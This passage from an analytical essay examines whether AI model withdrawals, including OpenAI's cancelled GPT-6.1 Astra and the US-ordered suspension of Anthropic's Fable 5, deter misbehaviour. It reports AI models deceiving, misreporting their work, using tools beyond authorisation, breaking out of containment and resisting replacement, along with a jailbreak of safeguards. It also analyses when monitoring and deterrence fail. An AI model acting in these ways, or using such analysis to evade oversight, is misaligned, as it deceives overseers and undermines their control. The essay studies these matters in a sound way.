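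It is hard to tell how much OpenAI gave up by doing this. It hadn't given a release date for Astra, so outsiders couldn't measure the delay. The finished model, GPT-6 Astra, was on sale by 11 September, five weeks after the first announcement. The company also had its own reasons to secure its research systems after the breach, since another escape could have led to lawsuits or new regulation.

### The launch that OpenAI cancelled

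OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of GPT-6 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it had cancelled the release. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done.

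The model did worse than its predecessor on tests of both, according to Kanchwala in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that it used outside tools and services beyond the scope of its task without asking permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that it had also become more persistent in completing tasks. Persistence is a large part of what customers pay for in an agent, so OpenAI was giving up something valuable by withholding the model.

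This decision is better evidence of the company's resolve than the rollback was. In April 2025, OpenAI overruled its testers and launched. In September 2026, when it had a model that misreported its own actions, it kept the promise it had made after the earlier mistake. The evidence of problems was stronger the second time, because they appeared in formal tests and not only in testers' impressions. Still, a less careful developer might well have launched. If 60 of every 100 irresolute developers would have cancelled, the decision raises a reputation of 0.10 to about 0.16.

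Several things may have made cancelling easier. Safety was already in the news, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that heavy use of Astra had forced the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A developer that can't serve everyone who wants to pay loses less by postponing a launch, unless the new model would have needed less computing power.

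The loss was also temporary. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. The new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to company figures reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

Some early testers complained that the new model got stuck in loops and stopped before finishing tasks, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI thought that some of them had missed last-minute improvements. The company may have given up some of the persistence that made GPT-6.1 Astra overstep, in which case the cancellation also had a lasting drawback, but the complaints may be unrelated to the cancellation.

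### What a cancelled launch leaves untested

Giving up a launch usually costs a developer much less than withdrawing the product it already sells. Suppose it earns 100 a month from its current model and would earn 120 from the new one. Cancelling the launch costs it 20 a month, while withdrawing the current model without a replacement costs 100 a month, even if every customer later returns. If a fifth as many developers would accept a loss five times as large, a developer willing to cancel has only a one-in-five chance of also being willing to withdraw. A challenger that complies only when punishment is more likely than not would therefore defect.

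The opposition also differed. The people who complained in August 2025 had built habits and work around GPT-4o. Nobody outside OpenAI had done this with GPT-6.1 Astra, and customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore faced no comparable pressure in September 2026 and never had to show that it could withstand the kind that brought GPT-4o back.

Outsiders may not hear about a cancelled launch. Ray (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. Other developers may have quietly dropped models for similar reasons, which would not have improved their reputations.

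A company's willingness to cancel launches can still influence its own teams, who have a reason to train a model differently if they know a deceptive one won't ship. But this only helps with problems that testers find before release. The flattering update passed its tests, and so would a system that behaved well until many people depended on it. After release, only the threat of withdrawal could deter such a system.

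### No clear case of a costly withdrawal

Here are OpenAI's decisions side by side:

| Decision | What prompted it | What users lost | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback of GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Excessive flattery | A week-old update | Yes |
| Removal of GPT-4o, August 2025 | Launch of GPT-5 | A model that many preferred | No, paying users soon got it back |
| Retirement of GPT-4o, February 2026 | Newer models and low use | A model that 0.1% chose each day | Yes |
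| Halt to some work on Astra, August 2026 | Possible cyber capabilities and a breach by another model | Nothing they already had | For some weeks |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception and unauthorised actions | Nothing they already had | Yes, but a successor followed in November |

Users lost almost nothing when developers withdrew models that had misbehaved. The one withdrawal that hurt many users was unrelated to misbehaviour, and OpenAI reversed it for paying users.

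There seems to be no public case in which a developer chose to withdraw a profitable model, without offering customers a close substitute, because the model itself had misbehaved.

Older withdrawals over bad behaviour involved products that few people relied on. Microsoft took Tay, a free experimental chatbot, offline in 2016, within a day of launch, after users provoked it into posting racist messages. In 2022, Meta removed the free public demonstration of Galactica, an experimental model for scientific writing, after three days because it produced convincing nonsense. Google came somewhat closer to withdrawing a product people relied on when it stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people in February 2024, after it had produced historically absurd ones. The company took about six months to begin restoring the feature, but the rest of the chatbot stayed available.

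The lack of a case is only weak evidence that developers are irresolute. Most misbehaviour so far has had a less drastic remedy, such as restoring an earlier version, changing the model's instructions or blocking one feature, and a resolute developer would use those too. The absence counts against a developer only if it kept a model on sale when only a withdrawal would have worked, and it isn't clear that this has happened. By late September 2026, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had accessed US and Australian government websites in ways it hadn't intended, but IANS doesn't report whether a model on sale was responsible, and tighter controls might have been enough.

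A company or AI system trying to predict what would happen to a misbehaving model that millions of people depend on has little to go on except the developer's interests. It can consider the number of customers and the revenue at risk, and how quickly GPT-4o came back. Anthropic cut off all of a valuable model's customers when it suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but it was acting on a government directive.

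## What have government-ordered withdrawals of AI models shown?

When a government orders a withdrawal, its main audience is companies, which can see how it treats their competitors. The most important case so far began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off every user that evening, and Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July.

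### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was the public version and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests.

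Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next few days. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times, and a source close to the company said the government hadn't objected. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

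Officials then asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down voluntarily, and it didn't. Accounts of the request differ. Digital Today, summarising a Politico report, says the company had 24 hours. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave the company 90 minutes and didn't explain the threat. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

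The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use the two models, even inside the United States, but didn't formally order a withdrawal. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. that day.

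A developer that could check its users' nationality could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans. The developer would lose less from the punishment, but the order would also disrupt fewer Americans, so the government might be more willing to act.

### Was the jailbreak serious enough?

The government feared that hostile actors could use the jailbreak to reach the hacking abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reports that other agencies hadn't reviewed the letter, and that Kessler said they didn't need to. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cites anonymous sources for a further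 worry, that an organisation linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

Anthropic objected that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In later tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one of them, but every other model Anthropic tested could do this too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic said that withdrawing models over such narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It still supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, as long as the process was set out in law and based on technical facts.

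Outside critics mostly agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. Sy and Hudgins write in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that dozens of researchers and tech workers signed an open letter complaining that the government had taken the best models away from people defending computer systems.

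Anthropic's tests are fairly strong evidence that this jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, although the company had an obvious interest in the result. The government hasn't published the evidence behind its assessment. If it knew of Chinese access to Mythos, the jailbreak may have been only part of its reason for ordering the withdrawal.

On either account, neither model had defected. Fable 5 had answered requests that its safeguards should arguably have blocked, so the case provides little evidence about how the government would treat an AI system that broke the rules by itself. The challenger was Anthropic, which had defied a request that no published rule required it to follow.

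### How access came back

Anthropic negotiated with officials every day for two weeks. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. The exemption covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to a Semafor report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models.

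By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and those requests then went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* notes that some users found the restored model worse than the original, with coding more restricted and even basic biology questions blocked.

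Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that matter for national security, quickly share information about serious jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary safety standard for the industry. Stanciuc adds that it agreed to report malicious activity to the government. Some of these promises extended existing work, since Anthropic had been working with the government on pre-release tests for nearly two years.

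It is unclear whether the government got what it wanted or gave way. The day after the shutdown, Sacks said the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable 5 could return. Anthropic then fixed it, and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the result. A resolute government could have restored the model on those terms. But according to Anthropic, the centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, so the fix alone is less likely to have changed the government's mind. Several news outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and fears that foreign competitors would catch up, though officials haven't confirmed this.

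Organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure were the first to get access back. This made sense for security, because the government trusted them and they needed the model for defence. But it also meant that the government ended the withdrawal soonest for some of the users whose loss of access would have mattered most. A developer whose system was essential to hospitals or power grids could reasonably expect a similar exemption.

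### What the suspension cost Anthropic

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a figure for its losses. It said in its IPO prospectus that similar government actions could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

One outside forecast suggests that the lasting damage was small. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compared predictions from before the order with new ones made while both models were offline:

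| Forecast | Before the order | During the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue in May 2027 | $93 billion | $93 billion |
| Chance of selling shares to the public by 21 May 2027 | 88% | 78% |
| Company value 90 days after the share sale, middle estimate | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
| Company value 90 days after the share sale, pessimistic estimate | $750 billion | $627 billion |

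Another company's successful share sale raised the middle estimate. Anthropic's revenue forecast held up because the order left its other models online, including those used in Claude Code, its fastest-growing product. After the government lifted the controls, the pessimistic estimate recovered to about $720 billion. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected during the suspension.

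These numbers are one forecaster's judgement, not a measurement of lost sales, but they suggest that investors had less to fear from 18 days without Fable 5 than from the possibility of a suspension lasting months or years. Fable 5's quick return therefore weakens the threat of another suspension. Suppose a company gains 1 by refusing a government request, a three-week suspension costs it 1.5, and a permanent one costs it 20. If the company thinks that one suspension in 20 becomes permanent, it expects a suspension to cost about 2.4, and it gives in when the chance of being suspended is above 41%. If it concludes from Fable 5's return that suspensions always end within weeks, it gives in only when that chance is above 67%.

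### What other companies could learn

Before June, an AI company could doubt that the US government could quickly take a popular model offline. The government has now shown that it can do so in an evening. One person told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would no longer "screw with the White House". In July, Kessler came close to claiming a reputation for resolve when a congressman questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to cooperate. Kessler answered that the industry now knew about the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread, according to S&P Global.

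The sequence of events also helped the government look resolute. It made a request, Anthropic refused, and the punishment followed the same day.

However, the government showed its ability to withdraw a model more clearly than its willingness to accept a large loss in doing so. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so hardly anyone had come to depend on it, and customers could switch to Anthropic's other models or to a competitor's. Anthropic bore most of the direct losses. The government did draw criticism, and it undermined its own programme for selling American AI systems to allies, as Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) points out, but an irresolute government might well have accepted those consequences too. The government also didn't commit itself to future withdrawals, because it published no rule about when it would act.

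Companies also had reason to wonder whether the government would have treated another developer the same way. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to allow its models to be used for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the export controls had anything to do with this dispute. If other developers don't believe him, they may conclude that it is safest to stay on good terms with the administration, rather than that they should fix jailbreaks quickly. A developer with friends in the White House might not feel threatened at all.

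There is some evidence that the administration wasn't targeting only Anthropic. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that it also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed, so it is unknown how the government would have responded to a refusal.

### What companies did afterwards

OpenAI announced the limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. It had already shown the government what the models could do, and it released them more widely in July. In August, it voluntarily told the government about Astra's possible cyber capabilities. Anthropic refused to pull Fable 5 in June, but by the end of that month it was promising officials earlier access to its next models.

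Companies would behave this way if the order had deterred them, but they had other reasons too. On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for sharing new models with the government up to 30 days before release. OpenAI might have taken part anyway. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) suggests that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale.

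The order didn't prevent that summer's hacking incidents. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July, and in August Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company misconfigured the test. A company that learns to obey the White House doesn't necessarily learn to contain its agents better. A government would have to punish poor containment to encourage companies to improve it.

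A threatened company can also try to remove the regulator's power to order withdrawals, an option that the chain-store models leave out. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic had called for a clear statutory process in June, so the draft may reflect what it had wanted all along. But if companies respond to a withdrawal by lobbying against the power to order one, even a convincing display of resolve could leave the regulator weaker.

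### Earlier blocks in other countries

Other governments had blocked AI services before, usually over privacy or offensive content. The best-known early case is Italy's order against ChatGPT. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that OpenAI had to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI cut off access from Italy. The regulator objected that the company had no legal basis for training on so much personal data and didn't check users' ages. In April it published conditions for lifting the order, and ChatGPT returned on the 28th.

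In 2025, South Korea suspended downloads of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's chatbot app, but people who already had it could keep using it. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of others without their consent.

| Service and country | What the company changed or promised | Time until it returned |
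|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Clearer privacy information, a way to opt out of training, and an age check | 4 weeks |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | A new privacy policy, a way to opt out of training, and an end to some data transfers | 10 weeks |
| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | Stronger safeguards on images | 12 days |
| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | Written commitments to prevent misuse | 3 weeks |
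| Fable 5, United States, 2026 | A new classifier and closer cooperation with the government | Under 3 weeks |

All five services came back within ten weeks, after changes that most companies would find bearable. The regulators got the changes they demanded and then had no reason to keep the services offline. But a company looking at the table could decide to launch first and negotiate later, since at worst it would expect to lose one market for a few weeks and make some changes that it might have had to make anyway. To deter it from breaking the rules, a regulator would have to add a punishment that doesn't end when the company complies, such as a fine.

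These regulators also gave up little, because every service in the table had substitutes and the four outside the United States came from foreign companies. Still, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days after the Italian order and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks also rose. A block that many users can evade disrupts them less, but it also punishes the company less.

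Italy's later action against DeepSeek is a small test of whether such an order builds a reputation. In January 2025, less than two years after ChatGPT's return, the same authority asked DeepSeek how it handled Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it, and on 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing that data. The ChatGPT order evidently hadn't persuaded DeepSeek to prepare for the Italian regulator. But DeepSeek probably had little to lose in Italy, so its response is weak evidence of how companies with more customers there would behave.

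### Which laws require a regulator to act

The US acted against Anthropic under export-control rules. These let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will help the military intelligence services of certain countries. BIS doesn't have to send a letter, however high the risk.

It is also doubtful that these rules cover AI models used over the internet. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had stated in three earlier opinions that remote access to software in the cloud isn't an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that someone who sends Fable 5 a prompt never sees its source code or its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on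 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so the case may never settle the question. The government arguably looked more determined by acting on such uncertain authority, but the next developer may fight such an order in court.

The European Union has a firmer legal basis for withdrawals. Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to request one but doesn't require it to, and there was no public sign by early December 2026 that it had done so. The Act is stricter about AI systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 79, a national authority that finds such a system in breach of the rules must require the company to correct the problem, withdraw the system or recall it. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority must itself restrict or remove the system. Article 79 limits a regulator's discretion more than anything else in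 these laws, although the authority still decides what counts as doing enough, and most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

Several bills in the US Congress would clarify the government's power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A separate AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

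| Power | Status in early December 2026 | Does the regulator have to act? |
|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Used in June 2026, on doubtful authority | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force, apparently unused | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | Most duties for high-risk systems not yet in effect | Yes, after finding a breach |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | No, it could block dangerous models |
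| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | No, it could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Its approval would be needed for any advanced model to launch |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July | No, the duty falls on companies |

Under the MONITOR Act, a model would stay unreleased until the regulator approved it, so the company would have to persuade the regulator to allow the release, whereas under the other two main bills a dangerous model would launch if the regulator couldn't decide. Requiring approval would help most before anyone depends on the model. Once millions of people did, the regulator would again have to decide whether to take it away from them, and nothing in Hashim and colleagues' comparison suggests that any of the three bills would force it to withdraw the model.

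## Would AI systems learn from past withdrawals and be deterred by them?

Companies read the news and have revenue to lose. An AI system may lack both the information and the stake, so a record of withdrawals could deter a developer without changing what its systems do. For the record to deter a system directly, the system must:

1. know that the overseer withdrew earlier systems after they defected
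2. believe that the overseer would do it again
3. expect the overseer to catch its own defection
4. prefer compliance to withdrawal, judged by its own goals
5. act on this forecast when it has a chance to defect.

Deterrence fails if any of these conditions is missing. No public experiment seems to have tested whether real withdrawals deter later AI systems, but researchers have tested several of the conditions separately, usually with rewards, fines or rejected work in place of withdrawal.

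### How a model could find out

A language model gets most of its knowledge from its training text, which ends at a cut-off date, usually some months before release. A model with a cut-off in May 2026 would know nothing from training about the US order that took Fable 5 offline in June. Systems already in use when a withdrawal happens are therefore the least likely to know about it, unless they find it through a web search or read about it in the prompt, the text a model receives with each task.

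The delay matters because the stakes can rise in the meantime. In the earlier example with stakes tripling every year, one withdrawal deterred challengers for just under eight months. If news of the withdrawal takes nine months to get into a released model, the first systems to learn about it in training are already too valuable for the withdrawal to deter them.

A prompt is faster but less convincing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives two reasons not to use prompts to tell a model what the people and programs overseeing it want. The model may not believe an implausible claim, and a capable model may recognise the claim as part of a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. In one example, a model's reasoning described such a statement as a trap. A prompt warning that the developer withdrew the last model to break a rule could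 similarly produce good behaviour only where the model suspects a test.

In the chain-store game, every challenger sees the same true record. An AI developer chooses its models' training text and often writes their prompts, so it could leave out defections it tolerated or describe withdrawals that never happened.

An accurate record wouldn't necessarily help the overseer either. For now, the threat of withdrawal might deter a well-informed model less, because the record shows how quickly GPT-4o and Fable 5 came back and probably contains no clear case of a developer making a costly withdrawal over a model's own misbehaviour.

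### Beliefs instilled by training

To avoid the problem with using prompts, Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs through further training. They wanted to measure reward-seeking, or how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training.

For each comparison, they made two copies of a model and trained them on opposite sets of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and meeting transcripts. One copy's documents might describe a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words). The documents described what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted, but not how AI models behaved, so a model couldn't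 just imitate behavior it had read about.

Setting the two authorities against each other was necessary because, in early trials, a model that learned what one authority wanted often inferred that the others wanted it too. A change in its behaviour therefore didn't show which authority's preferences it was following.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models, each trained to please a different authority: the grader, the users or the leadership. It usually identified the right authority, though less reliably for the model trained to please users. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise.

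| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a log, showed a similar pattern. The late version also sided with the grader more than the early one did on harmless choices of coding style. The model's behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

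So a model can pick up a belief from something like news coverage and act on it later without a reminder in the prompt. This gives some support to the idea that a record of withdrawals could reach a model through its training text. But the documents were about what earns a reward, and a model may respond to that and still be indifferent to withdrawal. The invented documents also told one consistent story at great length, whereas real coverage of a withdrawal often includes competing explanations. Even with such consistent and lengthy documents, models in some of the tests seldom recalled what they had been taught.

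The experiment also casts doubt on the whole proposal, because if a developer can make its models believe in its resolve by writing documents, it doesn't have to withdraw anything. An irresolute developer could write such documents as easily as a resolute one, so a model that knew about the practice would have reason to discount any record it remembered. Real withdrawals are harder to fake because they leave traces that the developer didn't write, such as customer complaints and competitors' sales figures. A regulator doesn't write training text, so real withdrawals may be its only way to get a record into a model.

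### The chance of getting caught

A reputation for resolve affects only what a system expects to happen after the overseer notices a defection. Suppose a system thinks the overseer notices half of all defections and withdraws the system in 80% of those cases. The chance of withdrawal is then 40%, which is too low to deter a system that complies only when withdrawal is more likely than not. Even if the overseer always withdrew the system after noticing a defection, the chance would rise only to 50% and leave the system indifferent, so deterring it requires better monitoring.

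*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) studied how 12 language models respond to information about enforcement. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant under a rule that large orders must go to environmentally certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no penalty, Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. Compliance fell to 34% when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, and returned to 100% with a likely audit and a fine of $7,200. The model seems to have treated the weaker penalty as the price of breaking the rule. That price was low, since even if the fine had been certain, it would only have cancelled the saving. Other models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, complied every time despite the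 weak penalty.

A record of few withdrawals could encourage defection. A calculating system that learned that only three of 100 known defections had led to withdrawal might conclude that it would probably get away with defecting, even if it would have complied had it known nothing about enforcement.

More reliable proof may help deter AI systems. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town of AI agents that could steal from each other or fight. When victims could report a crime from anywhere, a tamper-proof record of every action confirmed 92% of reports, while witnesses alone confirmed 42%. In four of five matched pairs of runs, the run with the record had fewer crimes. Five pairs are too few to be sure of the effect, and the researchers had designed parts of the record system they were testing.

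### What a system would lose

Withdrawal punishes an AI system only if it sets back one of the system's goals. The system might aim to keep operating, to preserve its goals in later models, or to affect the world in a way it can only while running. If its goals don't extend beyond the current conversation, withdrawing it next week won't set them back.

Højmark and colleagues distinguish reward-seeking models that treat the grader's approval as an end in itself from those that seek it to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding changes to themselves. A model protecting another goal could have a lot to lose from withdrawal, while one that only wants high scores might not care whether it is withdrawn. The study's method doesn't tell the two kinds apart.

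A system might also comply for someone else's sake. In the purchasing experiment, the company would have paid the fine, yet some models still weighed it against the savings. A model that acts in its users' interests could avoid defecting because a withdrawal would leave them without a service. As more people came to depend on the system, this motive would become stronger, but the overseer's threat would become less credible.

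Some evidence suggests that models act as if their own continuation matters. When researchers placed models in fictional situations where they faced replacement or retraining, some models acted to prevent it. The situations were contrived, and behaviour in them may depend heavily on the details, so it is unclear how many deployed systems have a stable preference of this kind. When Anthropic interviewed its model Claude Sonnet 3.6 before retiring it, the model's answers about its retirement were mostly neutral.

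Reputation doesn't require a system to regard the withdrawal of an earlier model as its own loss. The traders in Selten's story only had to infer from a competitor's ruin what the chain would do to them, whether or not they sympathised with the competitor. A new model could likewise treat the fate of its predecessor as evidence about the overseer, even if it had no concern for the predecessor.

A system's relation to other models matters more when it considers its own withdrawal. If it wants certain goals to survive and expects its successor to share them, it loses little by being withdrawn. This could be common, since developers usually replace a model with one trained in a similar way. The system would lose more if the developer changed the successor's goals. Threatening to retrain may therefore be more effective than threatening to withdraw, and it is also more credible because users keep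 a working service. But the threat of retraining gives a system with unwanted goals a reason to hide them during training.

How a developer treats a withdrawn model also affects how severe the punishment is. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, partly because models might misbehave to avoid being shut down. Suppose a system gains 1 from defecting if it isn't withdrawn, and loses 9 if the developer withdraws and deletes it. The chance of withdrawal then has to be above 10% to deter it. If the system loses only 1 because the developer keeps its weights and may run it again, the chance has to be above 50%.

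The commitment therefore weakens the threat of withdrawal, but it also gives a system less reason to resist one. It should make misbehavior less likely in systems that would misbehave because they expect to be deleted, but more likely in systems that would do so for some other gain. It doesn't reward compliance, because it covers all models, however they behave. A developer could reward compliance by preserving only models that had followed the rules, but it would then destroy the models it most needs to study.

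### Deferring without a threat

A system may also accept being switched off without fear of punishment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the standard argument for this in 2017 with a model called the off-switch game. In the game, the system has the same goal as a human but is uncertain what that goal is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the human, who knows which. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 5 on average, because the human allows the action if it is good and switches the system off if it is bad. The system does best by leaving the decision to the human, because the human's choice reflects information the system lacks. A system that was already certain the action was good would gain nothing by waiting.

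In this model, waiting becomes less valuable to the system if the human also stops some of the good actions. Once the human stops more than 60% of them, the system does better by acting at once. An overseer that withdrew harmless systems to look tough could therefore make systems that share its aims less cooperative.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the idea to repeated decisions. At each step, the system either acts alone or asks, and the human either trusts it or checks. The human can't stop a system that acts alone, so safety depends on the system choosing to ask. Overman and Bayati prove that if the two sides' incentives are linked in a particular way and asking is a burden, any extra independence that benefits the system can't harm the human. They treat these conditions as instructions for designing an oversight system, not as facts about existing ones.

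They also tested the idea in a simple simulated world with patches of lava. The human corrected the system by choosing at random among moves that avoided the lava. The system still learned to ask when it was near lava and act alone elsewhere, and it finished its task without touching the lava. Training penalised unsafe moves, but through a reward that the human and the system shared, and no one threatened to withdraw the system.

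Deferring is worthwhile only if the overseer responds. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that has found that a shelf will collapse if it picks an item at high speed. The human operator can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. The pick is worth 430 to the operator if it is safe and −840 if it isn't, so it looks worth 49 on average, and the operator would let it go ahead even if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses. If the operator treated a question as a sign of danger and stopped the robot, asking would be worthwhile.

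A record of withdrawals could show AI systems that the overseer acts on warnings. The most useful case would be one where a system reported its own fault and the overseer paused it and fixed the problem. But a system that mainly wants to keep running would learn from the same case that reporting a fault leads to a shutdown. The overseer would need to know whether a system had this motive, or bring systems back quickly enough that even those with it would still report faults.

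### Seeing another system punished

In the experiments closest to a public withdrawal, a model learns what happened to someone else. Okamoto and colleagues told some AI purchasing assistants that another company had been fined. When the rule was softly worded and enforcement was weak, this raised compliance from 8% to 92% in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% in Gemini 3 Flash. News that another company had escaped an audit tended to lower compliance, though the drop was clear in only two models. Each percentage comes from at most 25 trials, but the two increases are too large to be due to chance.

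The reason the news worked is less clear. The models may have raised their estimate of the chance of a fine, which would be deterrence, or they may have taken the fine as a sign of what companies are supposed to do. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes sanctions in the second way, as expressions of disapproval that show everyone who hears about them what is normal. If that is the main effect, a clear public condemnation might work nearly as well as a costly withdrawal, and the overseer's resolve would hardly matter.

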